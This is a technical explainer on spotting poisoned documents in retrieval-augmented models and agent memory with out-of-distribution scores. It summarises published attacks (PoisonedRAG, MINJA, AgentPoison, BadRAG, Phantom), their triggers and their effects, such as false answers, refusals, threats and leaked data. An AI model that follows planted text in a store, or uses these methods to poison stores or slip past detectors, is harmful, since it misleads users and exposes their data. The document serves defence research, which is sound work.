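# Out-of-distribution detection of poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented language models

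## What is a poisoned document, and what could make it out of distribution?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers questions using documents from an external store. A search component finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG security. An operator can keep a RAG system up to date by changing the store, without retraining the model. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and many company chatbots use RAG.

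The store is also a weak point because much of its content comes from web pages, wikis, shared drives or logs of past conversations, which people other than the operator can write to. A poisoned document is a text that someone plants in the store so that the search component fetches it and it steers the model's output. Some defences treat such texts as outliers. They give each document an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how much it differs from a set of normal data, and remove the documents with extreme scores. The differences such a score could detect depend on where the planted text sits in the system and what it has to achieve there.

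### One question through the system

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", an example that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) use in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of these attacks. The work starts before anyone asks it. The operator cuts the documents into chunks, and an encoder (a neural network) turns each chunk into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same encoder or a companion to it turns the question into a vector too. The retriever then compares this vector with those in the store, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

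cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Some retrievers leave out the division and use the inner product u · v. The retriever keeps the k most similar chunks, often only a handful. In many systems a slower model then reranks them. The remaining chunks go into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps and places the poisoning risk at the third, where documents become vectors in the database.

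The retriever selects chunks that are closer to the question than competing chunks, without checking whether they are true. An attacker therefore only needs to add text to the store, not control the retriever or the language model. Zou and colleagues list several ways to do this: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a website that ends up in the store, or, for a company's private store, being an insider. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For assistants that index the files on a user's own computer, *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) adds spam email and drive-by downloads.

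Once in the store, the planted text must rank among the top k for the attacker's target query and then move the model towards the output the attacker wants ("Tim Cook", in the example). Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the question would rank very high but would not change the model's output. Their planted texts therefore have two parts, one for each condition.

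Researchers also measure the two requirements separately, and "attack success" can mean either. Arzanipour and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one planted document is retrieved, which covers only the first requirement. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), a study of a poisoning detector, multiplies the share of target queries that fetch a planted entry by the probability that the system then does what the attacker wants. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which studies attacks on LLM agents (language models that plan tasks and act through tools), reports 82% success at retrieval but 63% end to end.

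Part of the gap arises because genuine passages in the prompt may contradict the planted one. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the planted texts among the top results outnumber those that carry the correct answer. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and, in one test with 2,681,468 clean texts in the store, obtained the false answer 97% of the time. Five similar texts give a detector more to find than one would, but they are still a very small share of a store of 2.7 million.

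The retrieval requirement is more useful than the generation requirement for an OOD score that works on embeddings, because it forces the planted text to be close to the queries it targets in embedding space. The generation requirement concerns the text's content, which may be a false name, a slanted paragraph or a hidden instruction. A single wrong name may barely change an embedding that mostly encodes subject matter.

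### Attacks with and without a trigger

Published attacks differ in what the attacker can write and in what the user has to type before the planted text takes effect. In an untriggered attack, an ordinary query is enough. In PoisonedRAG, the clearest example, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance, then plants a few short texts that address that question. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object in *BadRAG* that such a text fails as soon as the user rephrases the question, for example as "Who holds the position of CEO at OpenAI?" This is probably too strong, since embeddings are designed to place paraphrases close together, but the attack does only reach questions similar to the chosen one.

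Agents widen the problem because many save their own past work. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) study agents that store each query with the reasoning that followed it, and later retrieve similar records as worked examples. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker needs no write access. If all users share one memory, the attacker can use the agent like any other customer, and the agent itself saves the misleading records. The stored queries look plausible, but the attached reasoning is harmful. In a medical example, it redirects a request about one patient to another patient's data. Across three agents, the attackers got their records into memory 98.2% of the time and elicited the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time. InjecMEM, which Gowda compares with MINJA, needs only one interaction. It plants an entry whose wording is meant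 to get it retrieved whichever retriever the system uses.

A triggered attack has no effect until the query contains a phrase that the attacker chose. AgentPoison plants records that are ordinary queries with an optimised phrase inserted, each paired with a harmful action. The retriever returns them when a user's instruction contains the same phrase. BadRAG replaces the single phrase with a group of natural terms on one topic, such as "Donald Trump" and "the Republican Party". Xue and colleagues planted ten BadRAG passages, 0.04% of the corpus, and the retriever returned them for 98.2% of triggered queries. One kind of passage raised GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted queries from 0.01% to 74.6%, and another raised its rate of negative answers from 0.22% to 72%. Phantom plants one document, and its trigger is a name that people already type, such as "LeBron James". The document can make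 the model refuse to answer, give biased opinions, threaten the user or disclose the retrieved passages.

| Attack | Described by | What the attacker can write | What the query must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | A few texts per question, in the store | The chosen question, or one close to it |
| MINJA | Dong and colleagues | Queries only; the agent saves the records | An everyday term, such as a patient ID |
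| InjecMEM | Gowda | One interaction with the agent | No set phrase |
| AgentPoison | Chen and colleagues | A few records, in memory or store | An optimised phrase |
| BadRAG | Xue and colleagues | A few passages, in the store | Any of a group of terms on one topic |
| Phantom | Chaudhari and colleagues | One document, in the store | A chosen name or word |

AgentPoison requires the most from the attacker. An ordinary user has no reason to type an optimised phrase, so, as Gowda points out, the attacker also needs a way to alter the query, such as control of the front end or an injected prompt. Adding the phrase to plain queries raised the cosine similarity Gowda measured from about 0.45 to about 0.78, and the share of target queries that retrieved a poisoned entry from a quarter to all of them. A test that omits the phrase therefore understates the attack.

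MINJA doesn't fit the scheme neatly. The patient ID it targets is a condition on the query, much like a celebrity's name. Dong and colleagues stress that their attacker inserts no trigger into other people's queries, but Phantom's attacker doesn't either. For detection, what the planted text has to resemble matters more. Phantom and BadRAG optimise a passage to lie close to queries that contain the trigger, whatever else those queries are about, and away from queries that lack it. PoisonedRAG texts and MINJA records resemble whole, ordinary questions. It is unusual for a document to be close to one phrase regardless of subject, so a Phantom or BadRAG passage is more likely to lie in an unusual part of the embedding space.

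### Out of which distribution?

Researchers developed OOD detection for classifiers, to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs. The designer collects a reference set of normal items, chooses a formula that gives each new item a score, and sets a threshold for flagging it. Energy, distance and density scores use different formulas. The choice of reference set matters at least as much as the formula, because a document can only be out of distribution relative to that set.

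An obvious choice of reference distribution is the whole corpus, in which case the detector flags documents that lie far from the rest of the store. AgentPoison looks vulnerable to this kind of detection. To make the trigger work without disturbing other queries, Chen and colleagues tune it so that triggered queries move away from the cluster centres of the benign entries and form a tight group of their own. The attacker is therefore maximising an average distance from normal data, which is close to what a distance score measures. Comparison with the whole corpus is much less useful against PoisonedRAG, because a store with millions of texts on many subjects holds plenty of clean documents that are more unusual than a short paragraph about OpenAI.

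If the reference set consists of past queries, unusual closeness to it, rather than distance, is evidence of poisoning. A planted text has to resemble a question to some extent because it must rank highly for some query, whereas most documents do not look much like questions. Gowda's detector uses this difference by comparing each new entry with the log of past queries and raising an alarm when the entry is too similar to them, relative to benign entries. A short text that echoes a user's question can be far from a corpus of encyclopaedia articles but unusually close to the query log. A detector that looks only for large distances from past queries would rate such a text as especially safe.

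However, the log has to resemble the queries under attack. Gowda's formal guarantee assumes that the victim's query is not an outlier among the logged ones, and a log without the trigger is a poor baseline for judging a document tuned to that trigger. Anyone who can submit queries can also influence what the log contains.

A narrower comparison uses clean documents relevant to the same query, which in the running example are genuine passages about OpenAI's management. These passages are also about OpenAI and close to the question, so a poisoned document can stand out only by other differences in content or wording. A topic-matched poison, written like a genuine relevant document, may differ from them in a single name. That makes it hard to detect with an OOD score, but the comparison is realistic because the planted text competes with these passages for a place in the prompt.

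### OOD queries and OOD documents

"OOD detection for RAG" can also mean detecting queries that the stored documents cannot answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the document embeddings vary, projects each incoming query onto a selection of those directions, and classifies the query as inside or outside the store's domain. The system abstains if the query is outside, which prevents the model from generating an answer from weakly related passages.

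One of their test sets contains messages that users of the forum 4chan sent to a real chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers found that the store contained answers to some of these messages, so they labelled a sample of 201 by hand. Because a hostile query can still be in domain, they treat answerability and harmful intent separately. They claim only that their detector identifies whether a query is answerable, and they state that their OOD detection is not equivalent to an adversarial defence.

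Detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) queries and detectors for OOD documents can use the same formulas. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest-neighbour distance as baselines for detecting OOD queries, and both can also score documents. But in a poisoning attack, the user's question is often normal and the document store appears to hold an answer, so a query detector should let the question through. High accuracy on OOD queries is therefore no evidence that a method can find poisoned documents.

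### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector scores nine documents, and a higher score means a document is more suspicious. The four poisoned documents get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five clean ones get 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the operator flags every score of 6 or more, the detector catches three of the four poisoned documents, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five clean documents, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 60%.

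The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the poisoned document scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank clean documents as more suspicious than poisoned ones. This happens if the detector treats distance as suspicious and poisoned documents lie closer than clean ones.

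AUROC does not depend on how rare the poisoned texts are. Zou and colleagues used a store of 2,681,468 clean texts and planted five poisoned texts for each target question. At an FPR of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 26,800 of the clean texts.

### Screening at storage or after retrieval

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) groups defences by pipeline stage, from retrieval and reranking to generation and traceback (finding the document responsible for a bad answer). A detector can compute an OOD score either when a document enters the store or after the retriever picks its top k documents.

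Screening at storage happens once per document and does not make the user wait. The queries that will retrieve the document are not yet known, so the detector has to rely on the corpus or on past queries. Gowda favours screening at storage for agents, whose memories grow with every interaction, and argues that earlier RAG defences assume an operator can clean a complete corpus offline.

A detector that runs after retrieval can use the query, needs to score only k documents, and can compare each one with other relevant documents. However, it adds some delay to each answer. All k documents have already passed a similarity filter, so closeness to the query distinguishes them less well than it would in the full store. The documents used for comparison may also be poisoned. Chen and colleagues say that their attack can in effect ensure that every retrieved record is poisoned. If planted texts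 fill most but not all of the top k, a lone genuine passage may get the most suspicious score because the planted texts resemble one another.

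## How does an energy score rate a retrieved document?

The energy score began as a way to detect images unlike an image classifier's training data. It combines a list of numbers into one. For a classifier, these numbers are the outputs for each class, while for a document in a RAG store, they are the document's similarities to a set of queries. This difference changes what the score measures and whether high or low scores are suspicious.

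### Energy over a classifier's outputs

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers for each input x, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x). A larger logit means stronger support for that class. To get probabilities, the softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The usual baseline for OOD detection was the largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, with a low value as the sign of an unfamiliar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the sum itself:

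E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

T is a positive number called the temperature, and log is the natural logarithm. Large logits make the sum large and, because of the minus sign, the energy low. Inputs with energy below a threshold count as normal, and those above it count as OOD. The threshold is set using normal data, so that most of it falls below.

The softmax division discards the overall size of the logits. If a three-class classifier gives one image the logits 10, 2 and 1 and another the logits 5, −3 and −4, the softmax confidence is 0.9995 for both because the differences between the logits are the same. At T = 1, however, the energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show that the log of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In one real pair, a photograph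 from the classifier's domain and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using energy. Divided by a constant, exp(−E(x)/T) can be read as a probability density over inputs, so that high energy marks an improbable input, and they argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because adding the same amount to every logit of an input lowers its energy by that amount without changing its softmax probabilities or the training loss. Training therefore doesn't directly control the quantity that energy adds to softmax confidence, and experiments are needed to test whether that quantity tracks familiarity.

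Energy detected OOD images better than softmax confidence on average. The main classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the OOD images came from six other datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, softmax confidence let through an average of 51.04% of the OOD images and energy 33.01%. (Liu and colleagues call this share the false positive rate because they count normal images as positives, whereas poisoning studies usually count poisoned items as positives.) The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on two of the six datasets. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, energy let through 73.60% of the OOD images and softmax confidence 80.41%, but Mahalanobis distance did far better than either, at 54.04%. The largest gain came from fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network on a large set of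 unrelated images, with a penalty that forced their energy up, after which only 3.32% of the OOD images got through.

Later work suggests that energy is one reasonable choice among several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares it with softmax confidence and the largest logit alone, and finds that each of the three suits a different network. *CORE* (2026) points out that all such scores miss OOD inputs that happen to produce confident logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that logit-based scores measure how unsure a classifier is about the label rather than whether the input belongs to the training distribution. For example, a model that has learned only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features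 the model uses to identify trucks.

### Cosine similarities in place of logits

A retriever has no classes and no logits. To use energy as a baseline in the MEMSAD experiments, Gowda replaced the logits with the cosine similarities between a document's embedding e and the embeddings q₁ to q_m of m reference queries:

E(e) = −T log Σᵢ exp(cos(e, qᵢ) / T)

The operator embeds the reference queries once. For each new document, the detector computes its cosine similarity to each of the m reference queries, divides each cosine by T, takes the exponentials, adds them up, and multiplies the log of the sum by −T. The calculation doesn't require labels, training or access to the language model, so it can run when a document enters the store.

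The sum is large if the document is very close to one query or moderately close to many. For embeddings of length 1, it is also proportional to a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate how crowded a region is. The estimate places a smooth bump on each query, with a width set by the temperature, and adds up the heights of the bumps at the document's position. Low energy therefore means that the document lies where reference queries are dense. The theoretical justification for the classifier's energy score does not apply here, because the encoder was not trained to give clean and poisoned documents different levels of energy.

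In Liu and colleagues' detector, an unfamiliar image has high energy. A poisoned document that lies close to a reference query has low energy instead, because at least one of its cosines is large. Gowda therefore flips the sign and flags a document when −E exceeds the threshold. Gowda measured an AUROC of 0.945 for the energy score against AgentPoison; without the flip, it would be 0.055.

Although it comes from OOD detection, the flipped score measures excessive closeness to queries rather than strangeness. A cake recipe uploaded by mistake to a store of software manuals is strange, but it is far from everything users ask about, so it has high energy and passes. An FAQ entry that repeats a common question word for word has low energy and may be flagged, even though it is exactly what users need. Li and colleagues' complaint about classifiers applies in a similar way here, because the score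 can show that a document is unusually close to what people ask but not whether someone planted it, which is what the operator wants to know.

When the reference set contains a single query (m = 1), the exponential and logarithm cancel, and −E is the cosine between the document and that query. If that query is the one the user asked, −E equals the retriever's score, and a detector that removes the highest values would remove the best matches first. The score is useful only when the reference set covers many queries and the threshold reflects how close clean documents normally come to them. Even then, detection and retrieval depend on much the same property, and Gowda bases a formal theorem about attempts to avoid detection on this overlap.

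### What the temperature does

Write sᵢ for the cosine between the document and query i, and s_max for the largest of the m cosines. The sum of exponentials contains the term exp(s_max/T), and all its other terms are positive, so the sum is at least that large. No term exceeds exp(s_max/T), so the sum is at most m times as large. Taking logs and multiplying by T gives

s_max ≤ −E ≤ s_max + T log m

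The flipped energy is a softened version of the highest similarity, and the temperature controls how far it can exceed that similarity. The excess is largest when the document is equally similar to every query. With 1,000 reference queries, this maximum is 6.9 at T = 1, 0.69 at T = 0.1 and 0.07 at T = 0.01. Two cosines differ by at most 2, so at T = 1 the excess can be much larger than any difference in highest similarity between documents.

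In an invented example with three reference queries, a poisoned document targets the first query and has cosine similarities of 0.78, 0.30 and 0.25 to the three. The 0.78 is close to what Gowda measured between AgentPoison's planted entries and queries that contain the trigger. A clean document on a general subject is moderately similar to all three queries, at 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40.

| | Cosines | −E at T = 1 | −E at T = 0.1 | −E at T = 0.01 |
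|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | 0.78, 0.30, 0.25 | 1.572 | 0.781 | 0.780 |
| Clean document | 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 | 1.522 | 0.535 | 0.451 |
| Difference | | 0.050 | 0.246 | 0.329 |

For example, the exponentials of the poisoned document's cosines at T = 1 are 2.181, 1.350 and 1.284. Their sum is 4.815, and its log is 1.572. At T = 0.1, dividing the cosines by T gives 7.8, 3.0 and 2.5, whose exponentials are 2,441, 20 and 12. The first query now accounts for almost all of the sum, 2,473, and 0.1 times the log of that sum is 0.781, barely above the highest cosine, 0.78.

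The poisoned document's highest cosine exceeds the clean document's by 0.33. At T = 0.01 the two energies differ by nearly that much, and at T = 1 by less than a sixth of it. At high temperatures −E is close to T log m plus the average of the cosines, with a small extra term that grows with their spread. The averages in the example are 0.443 and 0.423, so the energies of the two documents are also close.

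The ranking can even reverse if the poisoned document is unrelated to the other two queries. Suppose its cosines are 0.78, 0.10 and 0.10. At T = 1, its −E is 1.480, below the clean document's 1.522, so the detector would rate the clean document as more suspicious. At T = 0.1, the order is correct, with 0.780 for the poisoned document and 0.535 for the clean one. The reversal matters because a PoisonedRAG text targets one question, and most queries in a real log are about something else.

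A larger query log needs a lower temperature. In a log of 1,000 queries, a poisoned document might have a cosine of 0.78 to one query and 0.10 to the rest, while a clean document has a cosine of 0.15 to all of them. At T = 1, the clean document has the higher −E, 7.058 against 7.009. At T = 0.1, the poisoned document leads only slightly, 0.855 to 0.841, because the 999 weak similarities still contribute more to the sum than the single strong one. At T = 0.05, the poisoned document leads clearly, 0.780 to 0.495.

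The gradient, which gives the direction in which −E rises fastest as the document's embedding moves, shows the same dependence. For embeddings of length 1, each cosine is the inner product of e and qᵢ, and differentiating with respect to e gives

∇(−E) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The weights wᵢ are a softmax over the similarities, so they are positive and add up to 1, and the gradient is a weighted average of the query vectors. If the embedding has to keep its length of 1, only the part of this average perpendicular to e matters. For the first poisoned document in the example, the weights at T = 1 are 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, and moving towards any of the three queries affects the score. At T = 0.1 the weights are 0.987, 0.008 and 0.005, and the score depends almost entirely on movement towards the targeted query. With 1,000 queries at T = 1, no single query can have a weight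 above about 0.7%, however close the document is to it, because the exponentials of two cosines can differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

Liu and colleagues' advice to set T = 1, which leaves the user no parameter to tune, doesn't transfer to documents. They tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher values made normal and OOD images harder to separate, but they didn't test values below 1. Their inputs were also on a different scale. The logits in their example produced negative energies of 7 and 11, whereas a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Gowda prints the adapted formula without a value for T, so readers can't tell whether the baseline behaved more like a maximum or more like an average. Anyone reproducing the result would have to guess T, and the guess could change the outcome.

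At a temperature near zero, the score depends on one query alone, so a clean document that happens to match one logged question closely looks as bad as a poisoned one. An average is better at revealing an attack that is similar to many queries but not extremely close to any. Gowda's own detector adds half the highest cosine to half the mean cosine, which gives 0.612 for the first poisoned document and 0.437 for the clean one in the three-query example. Its weighting of maximum and mean is fixed and explicit, while the energy score's weighting depends on the temperature, the number of queries and the spread of the similarities.

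The energy score also depends on how often a query is repeated in the log. If the log contains n nearly identical copies of a query, they add n nearly equal terms to the sum and can raise −E by as much as T log n. At T = 0.1, a hundred copies add 0.46. A clean document with a cosine of 0.45 to that popular question would then score about 0.91, well above the 0.78 of a poisoned document that targets a question somebody asked once. Real logs contain many repeated questions, so an operator would need to remove near-duplicates or use a lower temperature. At T = 0.01, the same hundred copies add less than 0.05.

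Doubling the query log without changing the mix of queries also raises −E by T log 2 for every document, or 0.69 at T = 1. A threshold set on the smaller query log would then flag far too many documents. Dividing the sum by m before taking the logarithm removes this shift and leaves the ranking for a given query log unchanged.

### Energy models that learn when to abstain

A RAG system can also use energy to decide whether to answer a query at all. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, built such a test for women's health. Their system is supposed to answer questions that its clinical guidelines cover and abstain from the rest. The difficult cases are medical questions that sound as if the guidelines cover them, such as a request to apply a pregnancy protocol for diabetes to someone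 who isn't pregnant.

The energy is learned by a small neural network rather than calculated with a formula over similarities. A fixed encoder turns each query into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a trained network compresses this to 256. A second network then outputs a single number, the energy. The system may answer when the energy is low, and should abstain or refer the question to a person when it is high. This matches the original scale, in which unfamiliar inputs have high energy.

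For training, Shankar and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o generate questions from obstetric and gynaecological guidelines, and clinicians checked a subset. They selected 100,000 representative questions from a corpus of 2.6 million. They paired each with a close neighbour as a second good example and with a "hard negative", which keeps the form of the question but moves it to another specialty, for instance by changing "uterus" to "prostate". Easy negatives came from a general medical question set and from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The training loss penalises the network unless the energy of a good example is lower than that of a negative by at least a set margin. The loss also uses a log-sum-exp, in this case to combine the penalties from several negatives so that the largest count most.

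On the hard negatives, the energy model reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.949 for an otherwise similar network with an ordinary softmax classifier and 0.855 for a score based on the five nearest neighbours. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 23.5% for energy and 35.8% for softmax, although the paper's abstract gives 33.1% for softmax. On the easy negatives, the nearest-neighbour score, which needs no training, beat both trained models with an AUROC of 0.998.

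The training examples seem to matter more than the choice between energy and softmax. In their abstract, Shankar and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to the energy output and say that particular types of negatives aren't essential for hard cases. Their comparisons don't support this well. On a mixed test of hard and easy negatives, the energy model's AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.787 when it had trained on easy negatives only. After training on hard negatives only, both the energy and softmax models did badly on easy negatives, with AUROCs below 0.80 and false positive rates of 97% to 98%. By comparison, the energy model's advantage over softmax on the hard test was only 0.012. The hard negatives are also synthetic, and the researchers haven't yet tested the model with clinicians or in a complete system that generates answers.

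Like other detectors of OOD queries, the model would let an ordinary question through even if the store held a planted answer to it. One could train a similar network on documents, with poisoned texts as the negatives. The results on hard negatives suggest that such a network might detect small changes of wording that plain cosine similarity misses. But replacing "uterus" with "prostate" changes the subject of a question, whereas a poisoned text can stay on the subject and change only the answer. The operator would also need examples of the poison in advance, and a network that performs poorly on kinds of negatives missing from its training offers little protection against a new kind of attack.

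## How do distance and density scores rate a document?

Distance scores usually measure how far a document is from clean documents and flag it if it is too far. Density scores estimate how common documents like the one being scored are and flag the rare ones. The two kinds overlap, since a document far from all others also lies in a sparse region. Gowda's version of the energy score instead compares a document with past queries and flags it if it is too close.

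### Four scores on one map

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the scores disagree. Suppose the reference set holds eight clean documents in two groups, one for each of two subjects:

- left group: (1, 5), (2, 4), (2, 6), (3, 5)
- right group: (7, 5), (8, 4), (8, 6), (9, 5)

Their mean, or centroid, is (5, 5), an empty spot between the groups. Three new documents arrive. Document A, at (8, 8), is planted. Document B, at (10, 5), is a clean text on an unusual aspect of the right-hand subject. Document C, at (5, 5), is a planted text that mixes the two subjects.

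The embedding norm is the length of the vector, or its distance from the origin. A's norm is 11.3 and B's is 11.2, so we can't tell them apart by norm. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, in which case the norm carries no information.

Centroid distance is a document's straight-line distance from the mean of the reference set. It treats the set as a round cloud, although this one is long and flat. The clean document B is 5.0 from the mean and the planted document A is only 4.2, so B looks more anomalous than A. C is exactly at the mean, so it looks normal.

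The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance is the average distance to the k closest reference documents, though some versions use only the distance to the k-th closest. With k = 2, A's nearest neighbours are 2.00 and 3.16 away, so its score is 2.58. The kNN distance follows the shape of the data, and it is the only one of the four scores that rates C as unusual.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a document is from the mean μ in units of the reference set's own spread:

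D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the reference documents vary in each direction and how variation in one direction is related to variation in another. In this example, the variance is 9.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two directions are uncorrelated, so D² = (x₁ − 5)²/9.5 + (x₂ − 5)²/0.5. For A, D² is 9/9.5 + 9/0.5 = 18.9, and D is 4.35. For B, D² is 25/9.5 = 2.6, and D is 1.62. B's long horizontal distance adds little to D because clean documents vary a lot in that direction.

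| | Norm | Centroid distance | kNN distance (k = 2) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference documents | 4.5 to 10.3 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 1.41 | 0.65 to 1.72 |
| A (planted) | 11.3 | 4.2 | 2.58 | 4.35 |
| B (clean) | 11.2 | 5.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| C (planted) | 7.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Mahalanobis distance is also a density score. If the reference documents follow a normal distribution, the log of the density at x is a constant minus D²/2. A normal distribution has a single peak at the mean, which is why the score misses C. The kNN distance doesn't depend on a normal distribution, but it requires the detector to store the whole reference set and search it for every new document.

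Centroid distance did badly in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), an exploratory study of security-related attacks on a computer security forum with 67,941 posts and on 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The score was 1 minus the cosine between the document and the mean. This version would also miss A, because (8, 8) points in the same direction as (5, 5). The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged documents that are really planted, and its maximum is 1. Centroid distance reached an F1 of 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the forum, where talk of bypasses and injections is ordinary. The comparison used only nine attacks on each collection.

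### Perplexity as a density score on the wording

Perplexity applies to the text rather than its embedding. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that is 0.1. The perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. High perplexity means that the model assigns low probabilities to the text's tokens. The reference distribution is therefore the model's training data, and the operator's own documents matter only if they help set the threshold.

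Perplexity scores can make specialised but genuine documents look suspicious. According to Thornton, ordinary web text typically has a perplexity of 20 to 40 under GPT-2, a small, older language model, and technical documentation 50 to 80. A threshold of 60 would therefore flag much of a software manual, while one of 100 would let through almost anything fluent. Perplexity is most useful for detecting strings that an optimiser has chosen for their effect on the embedding, because these often read as gibberish, but it is of little use against a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it.

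Averaging also hides short anomalies. In a 300-token text with a perplexity of 30, replacing a token of probability 1/30 with one of probability one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 31. In a 20-token piece with the same starting perplexity, the same change raises it to about 50. A detector can therefore score short pieces separately and use the highest perplexity, but perplexity also varies more between clean pieces than between clean documents.

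### Retrieving text planted beside a medical question

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based a detector on Mahalanobis distance in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They first tested how easily planted text gets retrieved from medical collections. Each poisoned document was a question followed by target text, and the attack succeeded if the question brought that document into the top two results.

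The experiments covered all 225 combinations of three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of target text. The collections were medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and about two million PubMed abstracts. The retrievers were Contriever, trained on general text; SPECTER, trained on scientific papers; and MedCPT, trained on biomedical searches. The target texts included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and false answers to general-knowledge questions, so most of them were unrelated to the medical question beside them.

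Attack success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were lowest, at 58% to 64%, for Contriever on BioASQ, which consists of short yes/no questions. On MedQA, whose questions are case histories averaging 177 tokens, at least 95% of attacks succeeded in every set-up. Xian and colleagues suggest that added text changes the overall meaning of a long question less than that of a short one. This fits the MedQA results, but they propose it to explain the high rates on PubMedQA, whose questions average only 24 tokens by their own count. With MedCPT, 89% to 99% of attacks succeeded on PubMedQA but only 71% to 85% on MMLU, which has longer questions, so length can't be the whole explanation.

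The attack also survived rewording, which BadRAG had treated as a weakness of attacks on fixed questions. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 32 of the 45 set-ups tested. The other 13 all used MMLU questions, and the lowest rate was 52%. On Australian legal questions, without rephrasing, the rates were 78% to 92%. All these figures concern retrieval only.

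### Orthogonal augmentation

One might expect text about something else to push the document away from the question. Xian and colleagues found that it mostly pushes the embedding sideways, and they call this property orthogonal augmentation. Write f(q) for the embedding of the question, p for the added text and q ⊕ p for the two together. If the embeddings of q and p are close to perpendicular, then

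f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

where v is the shift that the added text causes. The inner product with the question is then

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

so a retriever that ranks by inner product scores the document almost as highly as an exact copy of the question. Someone who stands 3 km north of a town and walks east is still 3 km north of it, however far they go.

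To check this, the researchers added three sets of other texts to MedQA questions. With Contriever and MedCPT, the average angle between the resulting shift in the embedding and the question's own embedding was 92.5 to 99.1 degrees, and the shift changed the inner product by less than 5%. Even texts on related subjects can have nearly perpendicular embeddings. Two random batches of MedQA questions, all medical, were about 70 degrees apart under Contriever.

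Genuine passages are not very close to the question, which also helps the attack. Xian and colleagues measured the angles between each question and its five nearest textbook passages, which averaged 69 to 72 degrees under Contriever and 41 to 53 degrees under MedCPT. The passages' inner products with the question were 15% to 28% of the question's inner product with itself under Contriever, and 45% to 69% under MedCPT. A planted document can therefore lose a good deal of similarity to the question and still outrank the genuine passages.

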